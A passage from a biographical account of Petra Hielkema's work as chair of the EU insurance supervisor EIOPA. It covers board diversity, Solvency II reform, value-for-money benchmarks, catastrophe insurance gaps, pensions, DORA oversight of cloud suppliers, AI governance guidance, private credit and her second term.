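Hielkema made diversity a priority from the start. On 29 April 2022 she wrote to Tinagli, the French finance minister Bruno Le Maire and the European commissioner Mairead McGuinness, asking for diversity rules for the boards of insurers and pension funds. EIOPA's Board of Supervisors had supported the idea in principle a month earlier.

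The letter, *Diversity of management bodies in insurance and pensions* (Hielkema, 2022), gives three main reasons for diverse boards. Boards should represent the population. Members with different backgrounds are more likely to challenge each other, which reduces groupthink. Diverse boards are also likely to monitor management more effectively and so make the company more resilient. The letter cites no research for the last two claims and relies instead on the EU's banking law, which already contained similar provisions.

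She attached draft articles for both Solvency II and the pension fund directive. They would require every insurer and pension fund to have a policy for promoting diversity on its board, covering age, gender, geographical origin, education and professional background, and to pay men and women equally for equal work. Each insurer or fund would also set and publish its own target for the under-represented sex, in proportion to its size and the complexity of its business, rather than meet a fixed quota.

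In interviews she gave more practical reasons why so few women reached the top. She told Perez that companies tend to promote people they already know, and that many women fall behind while their children are young. She recommended flexible hours, visible role models and regular comparisons of men's and women's pay. She dismissed the argument that good candidates are hard to find, telling the Dutch insurers that a company can also train them.

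The EU later adopted part of her proposal. The revised Solvency II requires insurers to have a diversity policy with numerical objectives for gender balance, and EIOPA (2025) published guidelines on how to apply it. Hielkema continued to make the case in a speech in Athens in January 2025, urging financial institutions to treat diversity as a core governance issue and hold their leaders accountable for results (European Pensions, *Gender equality is a crucial driver of business success*).

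### The 2023–2026 strategy

On 30 September 2022, EIOPA published its strategy for the next four years, with six priorities: sustainable finance, digital transformation, supervision, policy, financial stability and EIOPA's own organisation (EIOPA, 2022).

It includes many of Hielkema's themes from the previous year. EIOPA planned to do more to identify protection gaps, partly by researching why people don't use available cover. It wanted simpler products with clear information, and stronger conduct supervision, which it described as still uneven across Europe. It also promised to examine whether its existing powers were sufficient before discussing any legal changes with the EU institutions.

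EIOPA developed the strategy after discussions with the national supervisors, staff and outside groups, so it is not simply Hielkema's personal programme. Bernardino had already worked on conduct, climate change and digitalisation, and Hielkema herself called the strategy an evolution.

Artificial intelligence was a small part of these plans. EIOPA wanted to use it, among other techniques, to improve early-warning models for financial trouble. Hielkema told ECON in October 2022 that new laws covering many sectors, such as the EU's AI Act, should take existing insurance rules into account. She told the Dutch association that insurers had used AI for years but called it a mathematical model.

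For 2023, EIOPA planned a one-off climate stress test, advice on revising the pension fund directive and the first work on implementing DORA, according to European Pensions' *EIOPA outlines strategy for 2023-26*. It also intended to tackle harm to consumers from insurance sold across borders.

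## EIOPA under Hielkema from 2023, and her second term

### The revised Solvency II

The review of Solvency II ended with a directive that the EU published in January 2025 and that applies from 30 January 2027. The Commission settled much of the detail in a separate regulation, which it adopted in October 2025.

Together, the two laws let insurers hold less capital against several kinds of investment. For example, the revised rules make it easier for shares to qualify as a long-term investment. Under the standard formula, an insurer with €100 million in listed shares needs about €39 million of capital against a fall in their price, before adjustments, but about €22 million if the shares qualify.

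Hielkema had accepted some relief for long-term investors in 2021 but thought the Commission's version went too far. She took a similar view of the outcome in her *Statement to the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee of the European Parliament* (2025), delivered on 17 November. She acknowledged that the review had taken up many of EIOPA's recommendations, but said only that EIOPA "takes note" of the Commission's political decision to ease capital requirements. She warned that the combined changes could increase the risks at individual companies and weaken the whole sector.

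Supporters of the relief expected insurers to invest the freed capital in the European economy. Hielkema said the lower charges on shares alone could allow insurers to almost double their shareholdings. She doubted they would all do so in Europe, because they often could not find suitable investments there. They might pay the money out as dividends or invest it elsewhere. EIOPA now has the job of monitoring where it goes.

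She also wanted each insurer's results in EIOPA's stress tests made public. In these tests, insurers calculate how their finances would hold up in events such as a market crash. EU banks and UK insurers already faced this kind of disclosure. According to Hielkema, European insurers had "fiercely opposed" even a limited version. She replied that secrecy protected the weaker companies from scrutiny, and that lower capital requirements made openness more important.

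She had also sought a common minimum for insurance guarantee schemes, but this did not become law. Under the Insurance Recovery and Resolution Directive, which the EU adopted alongside the revised Solvency II, the schemes remain up to the member states, and the Commission is to study the question again.

Hielkema was more specific about EIOPA's own powers than in her first hearings. She asked ECON to give the Board of Supervisors targeted powers to intervene directly when a national supervisor could not or would not act. The national supervisors would decide together, as members of the Board, and would keep their everyday work.

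### Value-for-money benchmarks

In 2022 Hielkema wanted to see whether existing safeguards worked before considering a quantitative test for unit-linked insurance. EIOPA consulted on such a test from December 2023 and published the method in October 2024.

The method groups products by features such as how long customers should keep them and how much risk they carry. EIOPA then works out the usual range of costs and returns in each group. If most comparable policies cost about 2% a year and one costs 3.5%, the supervisor can ask the insurer to explain the difference. A valuable guarantee or death benefit may justify the higher cost.

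European insurers objected that benchmarks could turn into a form of price regulation and push companies towards cheap, uniform products. EIOPA replied that the benchmarks would help supervisors choose which products to examine but would not set a maximum price, and that a product outside the range would not automatically count as poor value. The insurers' concern is understandable, since a company that expects questions about any unusual charge may stop offering the product.

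Hielkema connected the subject to the EU's plan for a Savings and Investments Union, which aims to move some of Europeans' savings from bank deposits into investments. She told ECON that people would invest if they could find suitable products, and pointed out that almost 10% of euro-area households had invested in crypto-assets. This shows that some households will take large risks, but it is little evidence of what the rest would do.

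In her January 2026 speech *EIOPA at 15*, Hielkema welcomed progress on the Retail Investment Strategy, a set of EU reforms to the sale of investment products. She named the strategy's European benchmarks among the tools EIOPA was sharing with national supervisors.

### Uninsured natural catastrophes

According to EIOPA's analysis, insurers covered only about 27% of Europe's losses from natural catastrophes between 1980 and 2024. Hielkema told ECON that the share was 25% for the most recent decade.

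EIOPA and the European Central Bank published a discussion paper on this gap in April 2023 and a more concrete, two-part proposal in December 2024. The first part was a European reinsurance scheme, run jointly by the public and private sectors, which insurers or national schemes could join by paying premiums. A flood in Austria and an earthquake in Greece are unlikely to happen in the same year, so a scheme that covers both needs less capital than two separate ones. The European scheme could also pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose holders lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

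The second part was an EU fund to help governments rebuild roads, schools and other public property. Member states would pay into it.

Any such arrangement could leave safer countries subsidising riskier ones, or lead governments to neglect flood defences because they expect help. To address these problems, EIOPA and the ECB proposed that premiums for the reinsurance scheme reflect each participant's risk, and that governments carry out agreed preventive measures to get the full benefit of the fund.

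In November 2025, Hielkema was still asking ECON for an EU-wide mechanism of this kind to cover the most extreme losses. She also made more modest proposals for simple product standards that would make policies easier to compare, and for better data sharing between banks and insurers, since both need to know, for example, the flood risk of a house by a river.

EIOPA's plan for 2026 included improving catastrophe models, according to MLex's *Financial stability, digitalization key for EU insurance supervisor in 2026* (2025). In autumn 2026, EIOPA warned that extreme heat was adding to the risks facing insurers and pension funds, according to Claims Journal's *EU's Insurance Watchdog Warns of Risks Tied to Extreme Heat* (2026).

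### Supplementary pensions

Hielkema argued to ECON for expanding supplementary pensions, the workplace and personal savings that people build up on top of a state pension. She said that half of the EU's population was over 45, that by 2050 there would be fewer than two people of working age for each pensioner, and that more than 20% of older Europeans were already at risk of poverty.

EIOPA recommended automatic enrolment, in which employees join a pension scheme unless they opt out. Automatic enrolment relies on the same inertia that otherwise keeps people from saving. EIOPA also wanted stronger supervision and better value for money, because automatic enrolment puts people into products they have not chosen.

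When the pan-European personal pension product (PEPP) was launched in 2022, Hielkema asked for patience. By 2025 EIOPA was proposing changes to it, including simpler default options, less elaborate advice and a "EuroPension" label for products that met EU standards. She said the aim was to make the product scalable, which suggests that the first version had not spread widely. The Commission proposed revisions to the PEPP and pension fund laws in November 2025.

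Parliament returned to the subject twice in 2026. On 8 April, ECON held a hearing on pension funds and insurers in capital markets. EIOPA sent Patrick Hoedjes, its head of policy and supervisory convergence. In *EIOPA statement for ECON public hearing* (2026), he linked the two sectors' investments to Europe's growth, competitiveness and autonomy.

Hielkema appeared before ECON on 28 September, four weeks into her second term, with the heads of the other two ESAs. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Eiopa*, she described public pensions as the cornerstone of the system. She said that an ageing population and pressure on public finances were making supplementary pensions increasingly important, and that they could also support long-term investment. European insurers and pension funds together held about €13.7 trillion in assets, and workplace pension institutions served more than 76 million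 people.

### DORA and technology suppliers

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage their IT risks, report serious incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers.

DORA also addresses the risk that a failure at one cloud company used by hundreds of banks and insurers could interrupt payments and claims across Europe. No single firm can solve this problem, and a national supervisor sees only the firms in its own country and has no general authority over the cloud company. DORA therefore lets the ESAs designate certain suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

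Hielkema, whose division at DNB had run cyber tests and overseen payment infrastructure, chaired the Joint Committee during the first year of this work. According to her *Statement by Petra Hielkema, Chairperson of the Joint Committee of the ESAs* (2025), national authorities collected the firms' registers in the first half of 2025. The ESAs then used the registers to assess which suppliers mattered most. Between July and October, they contacted the companies they planned to designate. Hielkema told ECON on 17 November that the first list was about to appear.

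The ESAs published it the next day. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as SAP and Bloomberg.

One of the three ESAs leads the oversight of each supplier, with help from a joint team of examiners. That authority can demand documents, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can require financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier's service. That would be hard with a large cloud company, because its customers might need months or years to move their systems elsewhere.

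Hielkema said the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal was a reminder of the risk and had exposed weaknesses in cloud-based infrastructure.

### The opinion on artificial intelligence

In August 2025 EIOPA issued an opinion to national supervisors on how insurers should govern their use of AI. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when insurers use them to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and imposes detailed requirements on them. EIOPA's opinion covers most other uses, such as pricing car insurance, handling claims and detecting fraud. It explains how existing insurance rules apply and creates no new law. Insurers should check the quality of their data, keep records, treat customers fairly, be able to explain results, have people oversee the system, and protect it against errors and attacks. How much they need to do depends on the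 possible harm, so a program that sorts incoming post needs fewer controls than one that rejects claims.

### Private credit

Private credit is lending by investors other than banks, usually through loans that do not trade on a public market. An insurer might put €10 million into a seven-year loan to a medium-sized company. The loan can earn more than a government bond, partly because it is hard to sell. That also makes it harder for the insurer to raise cash if many customers cash in their policies at once. The insurer also has to estimate the loan's value itself because there is no market price.

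Banks withdrew from some of this lending after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulation tightened. Insurers could replace them because many insurance obligations fall due only decades later. At the end of 2024, European insurers had €514 billion in private credit, or 5.1% of their assets. Occupational pension funds had another €128 billion, or 4.4%, according to *EU Insurers Need to Grasp Private Credit Risks, Watchdog Says* (Comfort and Lacqua, 2026).

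Hielkema discussed the risks with Bloomberg in London on 4 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Insurers Acting Like Banks Must Grasp Loan Risk, EIOPA Says* (2026), she said some European insurers did not yet have the skills for what used to be bank business. She said they needed models of how likely a borrower was to default and how much the insurer would then lose, and that companies that could not do this should "first get ready".

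She was more worried about structured products than about property loans and mortgages, which made up most of the €514 billion and which insurers and their supervisors knew well. Structured products bundle many loans and divide the income into slices. The holders of one slice take the first losses and the holders of another are paid first, so two investors in the same bundle can face very different risks. Hielkema said that these products were more common in the United States, but that European insurers' obligations could run for longer, which made it particularly important to understand when money would come in and go out.

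The revised Solvency II makes some of these investments more attractive by lowering the capital charges on securitised assets, which are loans packaged and sold to investors. Private capital firms such as Blackstone, Apollo and Pimco hoped to win up to €80 billion of business from the change, according to *Private Capital Giants Target €80 Billion From EU's Insurance Regulatory Revamp* (Kehnscherper, Schwartzkopff and Duarte, 2026). Investment firms complained that cautious insurers, bureaucracy and sceptical regulators could slow the shift. Fabian Gerlich of Deutsche Asset Management said the checks and paperwork required of investors could be a hurdle.

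Hielkema told Bloomberg that private credit could bring innovation and new capital, provided that insurers had a reasonable understanding of the risks. She would presumably answer the complaint about paperwork by saying that an insurer needs much of the same information to value the investment.

### Private equity owners

Some investment firms also buy insurers outright. Private equity firms, which raise money from investors to buy companies, are drawn to insurers because premiums provide a steady supply of money to invest. But these firms typically aim to sell a company after about five years, while a life insurer may owe its customers payments for another 40 years.

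Private equity owned 2.4% of the European insurance market in 2026, but its share was about 20% in Greece and 16% in Portugal and Luxembourg, according to Canepa (2026) in *EU Insurance Regulator Demands Long-Term View From Private Equity Buyers*.

In February 2026 EIOPA began consulting on a supervisory statement about how national authorities should assess and oversee such owners. Hielkema explained the approach to Reuters in July. A buyer would have to say how long it expected to own the insurer and what it planned to do with it. "Long term is not five years," she said. Supervisors would also look at the ownership structure, the investment strategy and any transactions between the insurer and the rest of the group. She was concerned that an owner might put policyholders' money into its own riskier investments, or leave the insurer weaker when it sold.

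She acknowledged that private equity could bring capital, expertise and competition. EIOPA had still to finalise the statement when she spoke.

It was also preparing one on asset-intensive reinsurance, which she expected around the end of 2026. In these deals, an insurer transfers the investment risk on a block of policies to a reinsurer, along with a large amount of assets. The reinsurer may belong to the same group and be based offshore, for example in the Cayman Islands. The customer still has a contract with the original insurer, but that insurer's ability to pay in 30 years may depend largely on the reinsurer's investments. Hielkema told Bloomberg that it was more important for supervisors to know who owned the risk than who owned the insurer.

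### Other roles

Hielkema chaired the Joint Committee in 2025, as she had in 2022. Besides its work on DORA, the committee recommended simpler rules for securitisation in March and warned consumers about crypto-assets in October. The EU institutions were then trying to reduce the burden of financial regulation. She told ECON that the ESAs supported simpler rules but did not want simplification to become deregulation.

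Her EIOPA biography also lists her as a member of the DORA Oversight Forum, where the authorities coordinate their oversight of technology suppliers, and of the ESRB's Steering Committee, which prepares General Board meetings.

The IAIS elected her to a two-year term as vice-chair of its Executive Committee in December 2024, according to EIOPA's *The IAIS elects Petra Hielkema as Vice Chair of the Executive Committee* (2024). The committee has 40 members and sets the association's overall direction. In early 2025 the other two vice-chairs were Andrew Mais of the United States and Siham Ramli of Morocco, according to the IAIS leadership page. Shigeru Ariizumi of Japan was the chair.

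She also leads the IAIS FinTech Forum, where supervisors share their experience with new technology in insurance. Her IAIS profile lists her as its chair, while EIOPA uses the title "Champion". The forum supports a committee led by Peter Braumüller, who stood in as EIOPA chair before she arrived.

Her two-year term as vice-chair was due to run out at the end of 2026. A calendar from NAIC (2026), the association of US insurance regulators, lists the IAIS's annual general meeting in Hong Kong from 9 to 13 November. It is unclear whether the IAIS renewed her term or chose a successor.

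### The second term

The Board of Supervisors evaluates an EIOPA chair during the last nine months of her first term, considering what she achieved, how she achieved it and what EIOPA will need in the coming years. Extending her term requires no new competition or vote in Parliament.

The Board found Hielkema's performance satisfactory and recommended a second term. The member states' ambassadors approved the extension on 25 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve extension of EIOPA Chairperson's mandate* (2026). The Council of the European Union adopted the decision on 30 March and published it on 10 April. The decision summarises the evaluation in one sentence and does not discuss particular results. EIOPA's own announcement (2026) was warmer, praising her "successful leadership", but it is not an independent assessment.

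Hielkema said in the announcement that she was honoured to continue and wanted a stable financial sector that put consumers first. She also wanted insurers and pension funds to be ready for people's changing needs and to make society more resilient.

She had described her plans in more detail at EIOPA's anniversary conference on 29 January, two weeks after EIOPA launched its strategy to 2030, which covers most of her second term. The strategy aims to improve the single market, help society withstand risks, and make supervision simpler and faster. Hielkema summed up her approach to the single market as "harmonise where possible, centralise where needed". National supervisors would use common tools and data in most of their work, and act with EIOPA when a company harmed customers in several countries.

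She also promised more use of technology to spot problems early and less administrative work for companies, as long as consumers remained well protected. At the same event she introduced Damian Jaworski, who would succeed Fausto Parente as EIOPA's executive director. She had worked with Parente since her first months in Frankfurt.
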